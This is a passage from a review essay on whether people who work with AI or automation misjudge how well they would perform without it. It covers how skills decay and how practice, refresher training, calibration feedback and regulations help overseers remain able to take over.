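How people use the time they save could be just as important. The essay students had to stay in the room for most of an hour and had little else to do, so they read. The programmers were told to finish as fast as possible. Contractor and Reyes warn that the gains they found depend on students studying for as long as they would have without AI, and that many people use AI to save time. An experiment could test this by letting half of the essay students leave as soon as they finished.

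In both respects, most overseers are closer to the pupils with GPT Base than to the essay students. The AI does the work they would have to take over, and employers usually introduce it to reduce the time overseers spend on that work.

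## Do people know how well they will perform without help?

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Turkish pupils who practised mathematics with GPT Base did not recognise that they had done worse in the exam as a result. This is unsurprising, because a pupil who scores 27% does not see the 32% they might have scored after practising alone. Many overseers have even less evidence of their own ability, because they never work unaided.

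Researchers use several different questions to get people to assess themselves, and the answers are easy to confuse.

| Judgement | Example of a question | What the answer should match |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of assisted work | How many of today's cases did the software and I get right? | The joint score |
| Own ability | How good was I on the cases I have just done alone? | The unaided score on those cases |
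| Next unaided performance | How many of the next ten cases will I get right alone? | The unaided score on the next ten |

A person can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Researchers have measured the forecast least often, although it matters most for a takeover.

### Judging work done with AI

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. ChatGPT was open beside each problem, and everyone had to send it at least one message before answering. Participants got about 13 problems right, three more than people who had solved the same problems without AI in earlier research. But they thought they had got about 17 right, an overestimate of roughly 20 percentage points.

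A second study with 452 people found the same pattern even when the researchers offered money for accurate self-assessment, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In the first study, people with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their scores less accurately.

Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most ChatGPT users rarely sent more than one message per question. Someone who pastes in a problem and accepts the reply has little reasoning of their own to check it against, so their estimate of how well they did depends mostly on how good they think ChatGPT is.

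When people take this test without AI, low scorers tend to overrate themselves more than high scorers do (the Dunning–Kruger effect). This pattern disappeared when people used AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, suggests that people judge themselves by the quality of the output instead of by their own understanding. A simpler explanation is that a score achieved with ChatGPT is a weaker measure of the person's own ability. If the chatbot helps weak solvers more than strong ones, the low scorers in the AI group are no longer just the weak solvers.

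Koch also argues that people who judge themselves by assisted work lose the evidence of how far their independent performance has fallen. The first experiment by Fernandes and colleagues cannot show this, because nobody in it worked alone. Participants estimated how well they would have done without AI, but the researchers had no unaided scores from the same people to check those estimates. A participant who overestimated the joint score by four points could still have known exactly how well they would do unaided.

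People can also miss faults in assisted work because so much of it looks good. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) describes an experiment in which 300 people planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. About half, chosen at random, received an AI-written plan for the second and third events, from which the researchers had secretly removed three important steps. People with the AI plan included 18% of the missing steps in their own plans, while people who planned alone included 25%. Yet the AI group's plans were more complete overall, covering 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for people who planned alone.

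Long explanations may make this worse. Koch describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence after the help has gone

Overrating assisted work matters more when overseers don't give the tool its share of the credit. *Harder Than You Think* (Fisher and Oppenheimer, 2021) suggests that people often fail to do so. In its experiments, people who had received outside help became overconfident about how well they could do by themselves. Colombatto and colleagues cite similar findings that looking up information online inflated people's confidence in their own knowledge. This research predates today's chatbots, but chatbot users have the same difficulty separating their own contribution from the tool's.

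Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, measured people's confidence before, during and after they used an AI. The 270 participants read eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 of these guesses alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, and rated their confidence in each of their own guesses from 51% to 100%. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average stated confidence was also 80%.

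People's average confidence moved towards the AI's 80% while they worked with it. After the AI was withdrawn, their confidence moved back slightly but stayed 0.30 standard deviations closer to 80% than at the start. Their own accuracy remained at about 64% throughout. In the final unaided stage, 223 of the 270 people were more confident than their results justified.

Half of the participants were told after each guess whether it was right. Their lasting shift was 0.18 standard deviations, which could have been chance, compared with 0.41 for those who received no feedback. Most overseers are probably closer to the second group, since a doctor or an accountant may not find out for months, if ever, that a judgement was wrong.

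An important limitation of the experiment is that it had no comparison group working without the AI. People may have grown more confident over 80 guesses because the task became familiar, and since most of them started below 80%, any general rise would have moved them closer to the AI. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started above 80% came down, but regression to the mean would probably have brought some of them down without the AI.

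A control group that made all 120 guesses alone would show how much familiarity contributes. It would be even better to give some people an AI that states 60% confidence and others one that states 90%. If people's confidence follows the AI's, it should move in different directions in the two groups.

Li and colleagues also report that more accurate people were slightly more confident before the AI appeared (a correlation of 0.17), but not in the last stage (0.03). They interpret this as damage to calibration, but even the initial correlation was too weak for confidence to predict accuracy well.

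### Feeling more successful at a board game

The second experiment on self-assessment after AI help ended used Othello, a board game in which each player tries to finish with more discs than the opponent. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people who did not consider themselves skilled players finish three partly played games. In the first game, 111 people could consult a chatbot coach that had been given the best next move, while 100 played without it. Everyone played the other two games unaided. Participants rated their success from 1 to 7 after the first game and again after the last two.

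| Average result | Had the coach in the first game | Never had the coach |
|---|---|---|
| First game: discs, out of 64 | 27.3 | 21.5 |
| First game: self-rated success | 3.14 | 2.01 |
| Unaided games: self-rated success | 2.95 | 2.51 |

In the unaided games, people who had used the coach finished with an average of only 0.25 more discs than people who had never had it (95% interval: 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more). They still rated themselves as more successful. The rating was one item from a workload questionnaire that normally has six, but the difference would still be significant, though only just, after a correction for testing six items.

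This doesn't prove that the coach made people overconfident. Nobody knows what rating a player with 28 discs should give, so the people without the coach may have rated themselves too low after a bad first game. The gap in ratings also shrank from 1.13 points after the first game to 0.44 after the unaided ones. Within each group, people who finished with more discs tended to rate themselves higher, and the correlation was similar with the coach (0.41) and without it (0.43).

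Some players quickly changed how they rated themselves. One, who asked the coach for every move, mostly by typing "now?", narrowly won the first game and rated it 6, then chose 1 after losing both unaided games. Another lost heavily with the coach and rated that game 2, then chose 5 after winning both games alone. The researchers picked these players for their extreme results, but these cases illustrate how a visible result can correct a self-assessment within minutes.

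The most worrying result for forecasting is that, among people who used the coach and finished every game, those who did better with it tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31). Those who often asked for the next move had better assisted scores and worse unaided ones. Players who used their assisted scores to predict how they would rank against each other without the coach would therefore often have got the order backwards.

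### Predicting the next attempt

Both of those experiments asked people about work they had already done, while Maier and colleagues asked for a forecast. They had 704 people in the United Kingdom practise ten fraction problems, some with an AI assistant and some without. Participants then predicted how many of six new problems they would solve alone, and took the test. The table gives the results for two of the five groups, with the predictions calculated from the errors Maier and colleagues report.

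| | Never had AI (146 people) | Had AI (137 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved during practice | 68% | 77% |
| Predicted for the unaided test | 50% | 53% |
| Solved in the unaided test | 65% | 62% |

Both groups underestimated how many problems they would solve, by about half a problem among people who had used the AI and almost one among people who had not. The AI users expected their scores to fall without the assistant, predicting on average 24 points less than they had scored in practice, but the actual drop was smaller.

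The other three groups also had the AI, along with feedback or a points scheme designed to discourage copying, and they underrated themselves by similar amounts. Maier and colleagues found no significant difference among the five groups. But their test was for any difference, including differences between the four AI groups, so it is a weak way to detect an effect of AI itself. In a rough comparison, the 558 people who had the AI underrated themselves by an average of 0.59 problems, and the 146 who did not by 0.93. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time.

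That comparison was unplanned, so it is only suggestive evidence. As in the other experiments, AI users were slightly more confident relative to their results. Here, though, the extra confidence made their self-assessments more accurate, because people without AI underestimated how well they had done. Whether a rise in confidence is harmful therefore depends on whether people were underconfident or overconfident to begin with.

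The average can also be accurate even when individual errors are large. The errors had a standard deviation of about 1.6 problems, so roughly a quarter of the AI users in the table probably overrated themselves.

Participants also rated their confidence in each test answer after giving it. Maier and colleagues calculated how often a person's correct answers received higher ratings than their wrong ones, counting ties as half. Ratings unrelated to correctness would give 50%. The result was 75% for people who had never had the AI and 70% for those in the main AI group, a difference that could easily be chance. But the calculation left out 303 people who got every answer right or every answer wrong, because the comparison requires both kinds.

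The conditions made it fairly easy for participants to predict how well they would do. They knew from the start that they would take the test alone, and they saw the correct solution after every practice problem. The assistant gave only guidance unless asked for more, and 39% of the main AI group ever asked it for a complete answer. Most participants had therefore just seen how well they did on the same kind of problem, whereas an overseer who has accepted a system's decisions for a year has no recent performance of their own to judge from.

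Colombatto and colleagues also asked people before each event how confident they were about planning it. Everyone planned the fourth event without advice, and people who had received AI plans for the second and third events were no more confident about it than people who had worked alone throughout. Colombatto and colleagues report that advice raised people's confidence during the events where they had it, but this gain does not seem to have carried over to the fourth.

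However, there may have been no overall gain in self-confidence to carry over, because in their analysis people with and without advice did not differ on average in self-confidence after an event. Advice weakened the link between confidence before and afterwards. People who began unsure ended up slightly surer than they would have been without advice, while people who began confident ended up slightly less sure. The question about the fourth event also did not mention whether advice would be available, so some people may have been rating how well they would do with it.

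### Predicting time and effort

Speed is another part of unaided performance, and people seem to predict it well. For *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), Yu, Cheng and colleagues asked 600 people how much time and effort simple tasks would take, such as adding 27 and 56 or summarising a short text. Another 1,001 people then did the tasks, either alone or with a chatbot.

| Average | Predicted | Actual |
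|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 s | 93.7 s |
| Time with AI | 43.3 s | 86.2 s |
| Effort alone, on a 7-point scale | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI, on a 7-point scale | 1.76 | 1.74 |

People estimated their own speed almost correctly but greatly overestimated the AI's, because they forgot, or did not know, how long it takes to write a request and read the answer. They correctly judged the effort of using AI but expected working alone to be harder than it was.

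These are averages for two samples. Although 307 people were in both, Yu and colleagues did not compare each person's predictions with their own times, so the figures do not show that individuals predicted accurately. If two people each take 94 seconds, but one predicts 40 and the other 158, their average prediction is 99, only five seconds too high. The predictions also came from people who had not just lost an AI, and Yu and colleagues removed wrong and poor-quality answers before calculating the times. The result shows that people in general have a fair idea of how long everyday mental work takes, but it is weak evidence about whether an overseer knows how well they would do a demanding job that a system has been doing for them.

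Another experiment by Yu and colleagues, with 592 people, addressed that question more directly. Some people did two tasks with AI and others did two alone, then everyone did two easy tasks and chose whether to use AI. People who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started alone. Those few minutes with AI also weakened their belief that working alone was faster, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. That belief was correct for easy tasks in the earlier experiment, where people took 60 seconds alone and 70 with AI.

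An overseer who overestimates how slow and tiring unaided work is could leave a failing system in control, even if they judge their own accuracy correctly.

### When nobody notices at work

None of these experiments lasted longer than a single session, but a workplace can rely on a system for years. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), both by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, study an accounting firm that did. The firm used software to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, which a business keeps for years. Accountants have to spread the cost of each asset over its useful life. For example, a machine that costs €10,000 and lasts ten years adds €1,000 in expenses each year. The work becomes harder when a client sells part of an asset or changes how long it expects to keep it.

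When the firm stopped using the software, it became clear that staff no longer understood this work well enough to do it properly themselves. Neither the accountants nor their managers had acknowledged this loss of understanding while the system was running. The accountants had remained responsible for the results, so they were overseeing work they could no longer fully check.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this as a vicious circle. As the software proves reliable, staff and managers become complacent. The accountants pay less attention to what the software does, make less effort to maintain their own knowledge, and check the results less carefully. Their skills fade, which makes them rely on the software even more. Each step also removes a chance for someone to notice the problem.

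This is the closest evidence to the situation of most overseers, but it comes from one firm and has no test scores from before the software arrived, so it can't distinguish accountants who forgot the work from any who never learned it properly. It also shows people failing to notice a gap in their skills, rather than wrongly predicting how well they would perform. An experiment that measures overconfident predictions would miss an accountant who never asks whether they could do the work by hand, though the firm would be just as unprepared.

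In *Does Using Artificial Intelligence Assistance Accelerate Skill Decay and Hinder Skill Development Without Performers' Awareness?* (2024), Brooke Macnamara and colleagues argue that AI could speed up skill decay in experts and prevent learners from acquiring skills, and that both groups may not realise it because they still perform well with the AI. They base this argument on earlier research on automation and learning, not on a new experiment.

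The accounting case fits the theory well. The results of Maier and colleagues do not contradict it, because their participants had solved many of the practice problems themselves and seen the answers. A direct test would be to have professionals who have used an AI for months predict how well they will do without it, and then work without it. Colleagues who never had the AI would need to make the same predictions, since they may misjudge themselves just as badly. People might also miss the fault despite regular practice, as may have happened with the drivers who followed the car ahead more closely after automation.

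### What a wrong forecast costs

Suppose a system makes the right decision in 70 of every 100 cases. Its overseer believes they would get 80 right but would actually get 60, so they override the system every time and make ten fewer correct decisions than it would have. A second overseer would get 80 right but expects to get only 60, so they leave the system alone and miss ten correct decisions.

| Per 100 cases | Expects to get right | Would get right | Choice | Correct decisions | Lost |
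|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident overseer | 80 | 60 | Overrides the system | 60 | 10 |
| Underconfident overseer | 60 | 80 | Leaves the system in charge | 70 | 10 |

The number of correct decisions lost by overriding a system depends on how much more accurate the system is than the overseer, not on how much the overseer overestimates their own accuracy. If a system gets 70 of 100 decisions right, an overseer who expects to get 95 right and gets 75 is overconfident by 20 points but is still right to override it. An overseer who expects 71 and gets 60 is overconfident by only 11 points but loses ten correct decisions by overriding it. Overseers therefore need to know how accurate the system is as well as how accurate they are.

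Experiments suggest that people act on their beliefs about their own competence. Koch reports that He and colleagues studied 249 people and found that those who overrated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. Koch also cites work by Ma and colleagues in which people with better-calibrated confidence relied on AI more sensibly.

In one version of the income experiment, Li and colleagues let whichever was more confident, the person or the AI, decide when the two disagreed, so overconfidence led directly to overrides. People with larger calibration errors had lower joint accuracy, with a correlation of −0.43. In another version, where people saw the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves, the correlation was −0.22. Part of this link is probably automatic, because someone who guesses badly but is as confident as everyone else will have a larger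 calibration error and will also lower the joint accuracy.

The invented overseers so far have either always overridden the system or never done so. Most overseers can decide case by case, and their decision matters only when they disagree with the system. Suppose that the first overseer, who gets 60% of cases right, chooses between two possible answers in each case and makes mistakes that are unrelated to the system's.

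| Who is right | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Both | 42 |
| Only the system | 28 |
| Only the overseer | 18 |
| Neither | 12 |

The overseer and the system disagree in 46 cases. If the overseer learns their true average accuracy, they will let the system decide all 46 and get 70 cases right in total, ten more than if they always overrode it. If they could also tell which 18 of the 46 they had right, they would override the system only in those and get 88.

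## What helps overseers stay able to take over?

Employers can have overseers do the work by hand at intervals, retrain them, give them less help while they learn, or show them how their confidence compares with their results. Each remedy addresses a different problem. To take over, an overseer must notice that the system has failed and remember what to do, and may be able to do only one of these.

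### Handing the task back for ten minutes

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested whether a short period of manual work makes people better at monitoring automation. In three 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator, participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while automation handled the engine-status task. They also had to notice when the automation failed.

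One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. A comparison group left the engine task to the automation throughout.

All the groups were poor at noticing failures during the first 40 minutes with the automation. The two groups that then did the engine task manually for ten minutes detected significantly more failures afterward than before, even though the task was automatic again.

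Doing the task may have reminded people what normal readings look like, which made a wrong one easier to notice. Or the change of activity may just have made them more alert after a long spell of monitoring. A comparison group that spent the ten minutes on an unrelated manual task would separate these explanations. If that group improved just as much, employers could rotate people between jobs instead of switching off the automation.

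The experiment ended about 40 minutes after the manual period, so it cannot show how often people would need another one. It also measured how well participants noticed failures, but not how well they did the engine task unaided.

For ten of the 90 minutes, people had three manual tasks instead of two. Giving the third task back only to people who monitor poorly reduces this extra work. However, real systems may fail so rarely that an employer would have to plant artificial faults to find out who those people are.

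### Regular work by hand

Longer-term evidence on manual work is weaker. Tatel found that accuracy declined more slowly in people who had occasional chances to perform a skill, and Ebbatson found that pilots who had recently flown more approaches by hand held a steadier airspeed. Neither result comes from randomly assigning people to different amounts of practice, so we can't tell from them how much practice is enough.

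*Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) safety alert for airlines, advises against quotas such as ten hours of manual flying a month unless scientific evidence supports them. It recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit, including whole departures and arrivals at least periodically. The captain decides when to do so based on the weather, traffic, time of day and the crew's experience.

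If pilots who rarely fly by hand lose confidence and so rely more on automation, leaving the choice to captains means that those who most need practice will be the least likely to choose it. A modest required minimum of hand flying would at least reach them, even if the exact number were somewhat arbitrary.

Which systems pilots switch off also matters. The FAA alert lists several combinations to practise, from switching off only the autopilot to switching off the autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust together.

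In medicine, van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation, and separate records of doctors' results with and without it. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study were already doing plenty of unaided work, so if the software caused the fall in their unaided detection, regular unaided work is not enough by itself. Separate records would let the hospital notice a decline, and doctors who know their unaided results are tracked have a reason to keep searching carefully.

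### Refresher training

Refresher training lets people practise for emergencies that rarely occur in daily work. *Counteracting skill decay* (Kluge and Frank, 2014) reports two experiments, each with 68 people, on starting up a simulated industrial plant. In the first, practising the procedure again and demonstrating the skill both helped people retain the skill, although demonstrating it was more mentally demanding. In the second, people either rehearsed the procedure without performing it or took a knowledge test. Both groups retained the knowledge, but their ability to carry out the procedure declined moderately.

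An employer who checks readiness with a written test could therefore overestimate it, because people may be able to list the steps of a start-up but not complete them in time.

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, compared three refreshers in experiments with 240 engineering students and analysed the results of 226. The students spent two hours learning to start a simulated waste-water plant by opening valves and switching on heaters in the right order and at the right times. A week later, some had a refresher of about 30 minutes and the rest had none. One refresher group practised the start-up four times with the manual. Another made a single attempt without the manual, after reading that a town's water supply depended on it. The third did computer exercises, such as putting the steps in order and finding errors in a faulty sequence.

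Each of the three experiments used a different version of the start-up. The table shows the share of possible mistakes students made on their first attempt in the third week.

| Refresher | Steps in a fixed order | Later steps depend on conditions | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |
| Exercises without operating the plant | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| One attempt without the manual | 39% | 60% | 48% |
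| Four attempts with the manual | 26% | 35% | 35% |

Repeated practice had the lowest error rate every time, but not all the differences were statistically significant. When later steps depended on conditions, the three refresher groups together did not make significantly fewer mistakes than students with no refresher. This is discouraging for overseers, because in a real failure they often have to choose the next step according to what the system is doing.

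Even the students who practised lost some skill. In the fixed-order version, they produced an average of 207 litres of purified gas after the break, compared with 329 at the end of training. Frank and Kluge compared each student's first attempt after the break with that student's best of four attempts at the end of training, which exaggerates the loss in every group but does not affect the comparison between refreshers.

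Frank and Kluge had expected practice to work better than a test, although other research has found that recalling material from memory strengthens it more than studying it again. Their experiments don't compare the two fairly, because one group operated the plant four times and the other only once. A fairer comparison would give both groups four attempts, one with the manual and one without. For employers, half an hour of repeated practice is a better use of time than half an hour built around one high-pressure attempt.

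Kluge and Frank describe refreshers as inexpensive and easy to provide. That is plausible for a half-hour computer exercise, but an airline has to pay for a full simulator, an instructor and the pilots' time away from flying.

### How often should people refresh a skill?

The right interval depends on how quickly the skill fades and how much loss is acceptable. If the loss grows steadily, a rough calculation is:

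months until refresher = (acceptable loss − early loss) ÷ loss per month

Suppose an employer will accept a loss of half a standard deviation. With the averages from Tatel's dissertation, accuracy would reach that limit after (0.5 − 0.25) ÷ 0.08, or about three months, and speed after (0.5 − 0.14) ÷ 0.06, or six months. If the employer would accept a full standard deviation, accuracy would reach the limit after about nine months and speed after about 14.

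Employers should not adopt these figures directly, because the length of the break explained only a small part of the variation in Tatel's data. Ruhr University Bochum (2022) lists other influences, including how complex the process is, how people learned it, and their motivation and experience. Two people in the same control room may therefore need refreshers at different intervals.

An employer could work out how often people need refresher training by testing them before each session, without warning or a warm-up. People who pass could wait longer before the next session, and people who fail would return sooner. Employers should accept less loss in skills that people need immediately, such as recovering from a stall, than in those they can look up in a manual.

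### Giving learners less help

According to the guidance hypothesis, constant help during practice improves performance at the time but weakens it once the help is gone. The hypothesis comes from research on movement, where the help is usually feedback, such as telling people after each attempt how far they missed a target. People who get feedback every time may rely on it and never learn to detect their own errors.

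*Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1988) summarises the evidence from a 1984 review by Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter, which drew attention to the difference between performing well in practice and learning. Most experiments had measured only practice, where more feedback helped. The few that tested people days later without feedback tended to find that more feedback during practice led to worse performance. In two of them, people given feedback on 10% of their attempts made larger errors in practice than those given it every time, but smaller errors on a later day without feedback.

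Schmidt and Shapiro point out a serious flaw in those two experiments. Everyone received feedback ten times, so people who got it on 10% of attempts made 100 attempts, while people who got it every time made only ten. The extra practice alone could explain why the group with less frequent feedback did better later.

Schmidt and Shapiro corrected this in an experiment with 48 students, who had to move a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, in 550 milliseconds. Two groups made 102 attempts each, one with feedback on every attempt and the other on every third. A third group made only 34 attempts, all with feedback. All three groups then did the task without feedback after ten minutes and again after two days.

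Students with less feedback had larger errors and improved more slowly during practice, as the hypothesis predicts. Two days later, their average errors tended to be smaller than those of the other students, but the difference was not statistically significant. The clear advantage of less feedback had disappeared with equal practice. Schmidt and Shapiro nevertheless concluded from all their experiments that too much feedback can make people over-reliant on it. They found a larger benefit from summary feedback, given only after a whole set of attempts.

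Later evidence is less favourable. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning*, pooled 75 comparisons from 61 papers, with 2,228 people. Less frequent feedback had no significant effect during practice, soon afterwards or after a delay. The researchers also found no evidence for the hypothesis's central prediction, that the effect of less frequent feedback changes between practice and the delayed test.

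The amount of feedback may still matter. The comparisons averaged about 30 people each, and McKay and colleagues judged the studies far too small to be reliable. An experiment with 15 people in each of two groups would usually detect only a very large difference, about one standard deviation. Results also varied widely between studies, and the researchers could not explain why.

The kind of help may matter more than how often people get it. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite's *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* compared physical guidance with feedback on results, each at two frequencies, and reported support for the guidance hypothesis. Physical guidance can prevent a learner from making an error. An AI that supplies the answer does something similar, whereas a learner who gets feedback on results still has to make the attempt first.

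Feedback experiments are therefore a poor guide to how quickly employers should phase out an AI tool. The Turkish school experiment is more relevant. There, the chatbot that gave hints avoided most of the harm but did not clearly improve unaided exam scores. A trial of gradual withdrawal would need to compare it with sudden withdrawal and with no AI at all, then test everyone unaided weeks later. If trainees are doing real work, they will make more mistakes while help is being reduced.

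### Correcting confidence with feedback

Feedback can also show people how good they are at a task. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) had people guess strangers' incomes, as Li and colleagues did.

They measured calibration in a stricter way than by subtracting average accuracy from average confidence. They grouped each person's answers by stated confidence, found the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps:

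expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose an overseer states 60% confidence in ten decisions and gets eight right, then states 90% confidence in ten others and gets seven right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the simpler measure gives an error of zero. The expected calibration error is (0.5 × 20) + (0.5 × 20), or 20 points, because underconfidence in the first group doesn't cancel out overconfidence in the second.

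In one experiment, 241 people made 20 predictions without AI. Ma and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of four conditions:

- The feedback group first made 20 extra predictions. After each one, they learned the answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and at the end they saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy.
- A second group had to consider why each prediction might be wrong.
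- A third group could bet on their predictions.
- The control group just made the predictions.

Feedback and considering the opposite both improved calibration, while betting did not. Considering the opposite was more mentally demanding than the other methods. The control group had the worst calibration, but its members believed more strongly than those in the two improved groups that their confidence was appropriate. Overseers' own reports are therefore evidently not a good way to find out whether they know their limits.

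All three methods also made people more accurate. For the feedback group, this may just come from practice, since they had seen 20 more cases with answers. Higher accuracy would reduce overconfidence even if people's confidence stayed the same. A control group that saw the same 20 cases and answers without the confidence feedback would show what that feedback added.

In another experiment, 117 people made predictions before and after seeing advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. About half received the confidence feedback beforehand.

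| Outcome | Effect of the feedback |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Improved |
| Accuracy before seeing the advice | Improved |
| Accuracy of the final decision | Improved |
| Wrong decisions when the AI was right | Fewer |
| Wrong decisions when the AI was wrong | No significant change |
| Accuracy in cases where the person first disagreed with the AI | No significant change |

The result for disagreements is important because it depends least on people's initial skill. It suggests that they became better at the task without becoming clearly better at deciding when to overrule the AI. They more often followed whichever side was more confident. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide, but they made more errors when the AI was confidently wrong or hesitantly right. Cases of these two kinds would make up seven out of 20 in the mix that Ma and colleagues describe for their first experiment.

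Each experiment lasted 15 to 20 minutes, so none shows whether better calibration survives months of assisted work. Ma and colleagues also did not withdraw the AI and ask people to predict their unaided results. However, the method should be practical wherever an employer has old cases with known outcomes. A hospital could show doctors recorded colonoscopies without the software's boxes, ask how sure they are about each possible polyp, and then reveal the laboratory result. The drawback is the time it takes to prepare and review the cases.

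### What regulators and professional bodies require

Aviation has the most developed guidance, though neither of the FAA documents described here is binding. The FAA's 2017 alert recommends that every training programme include an assessment of manual flying, and the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) adds that airlines should regularly evaluate pilots' proficiency at it. It also recommends that airlines help pilots regain their skills after an absence and ensure that pilots in enlarged crews, where several pilots share one flight, get enough time at the controls.

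However, US regulations require airlines to train pilots in specific manually flown manoeuvres, including recovering from a stall, making an instrument approach with a simulated engine failure, and flying without reliable airspeed readings, the problem the crew of flight 447 faced. The rules for pilots' proficiency checks also include the engine-failure exercises, so pilots have to demonstrate some manual flying.

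The FAA's definition of manual flying includes flying with the flight director on, so a pilot can pass a manual exercise while a computer works out the control movements. The FAA also warns in the 2022 guidance that pilots know many of the standard exercises so well that the exercises may not measure their underlying skill. Ebbatson's results support this concern, since even the weaker pilots had just passed their annual check. The FAA suggests adding less familiar tests, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

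In medicine, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, which experts agreed on through repeated rounds of voting. It covers what should be in place before doctors adopt AI, what their training should include, and how they should maintain their competence. It aims to teach doctors to use AI tools effectively, which is a different skill from working without them. The curriculum is a position statement from a professional society, so it cannot require doctors to take a test without AI.

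The European Union's AI Act is legally binding but focuses on system design. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI to build it so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a test of unaided performance, so an overseer could satisfy Article 14 by pressing a stop button even if nobody present could then do the work.

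Under the original Act, these duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Is the skill worth the cost?

Keeping a skill alive takes staff time, and if people practise on real cases, patients or passengers temporarily lose the benefit of the aid. Two quantities show when this is worthwhile:

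cost of practice = share of cases done without the aid for practice × benefit of the aid

gain from practice = share of cases in which the aid is unavailable × unaided performance preserved

In an invented example, software helps doctors find disease in five more patients out of every 100, and a hospital switches it off for 10% of patients so that doctors can practise. This causes 0.1 × 5, or 0.5, missed diagnoses per 100 patients. When the software is unavailable, doctors who have practised find disease in six more patients out of every 100 than they would have without practice. But it is unavailable for only 2% of patients, so practice prevents 0.02 × 6, or 0.12, missed diagnoses per 100 patients. The policy would cause about four times as many missed diagnoses as it prevented. It would break even only if the software were unavailable for about 8% of patients.

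This is a serious objection to practising on patients, but it is weaker against simulation, which takes time and money but doesn't withhold the aid from anyone. It is also weaker for experienced doctors. In the Norwegian study, only the inexperienced doctors clearly benefited from the software, so experienced doctors' patients would lose little if a hospital switched it off occasionally. Inexperienced doctors most need to learn to search for themselves, but their patients have more to lose, so recorded examinations would be a sensible place for them to start.

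The calculation also leaves out benefits that arise while the aid is working. If manual practice helps people notice the system's errors, as it did in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, it could improve every assisted case. But an employer who overestimates how well practice preserves skill will also overestimate the gain, and there is little good evidence on this.

Airlines have a stronger case for practice because a failed takeover can do far more harm than a slightly less precise flight. Pilots can also choose to fly manually on a clear day at a quiet airport, when passengers lose little. Switching off the automation still carries some risk, so the harder exercises belong in a simulator.

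Other employers may be able to let their staff lose a skill. If accounting software fails, the work can often wait while staff relearn how to do it or the firm brings in someone who knows how. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. The firm would still need a few up-to-date experts or good written instructions, and it would need to test staff occasionally without the software to find out how long relearning would take.
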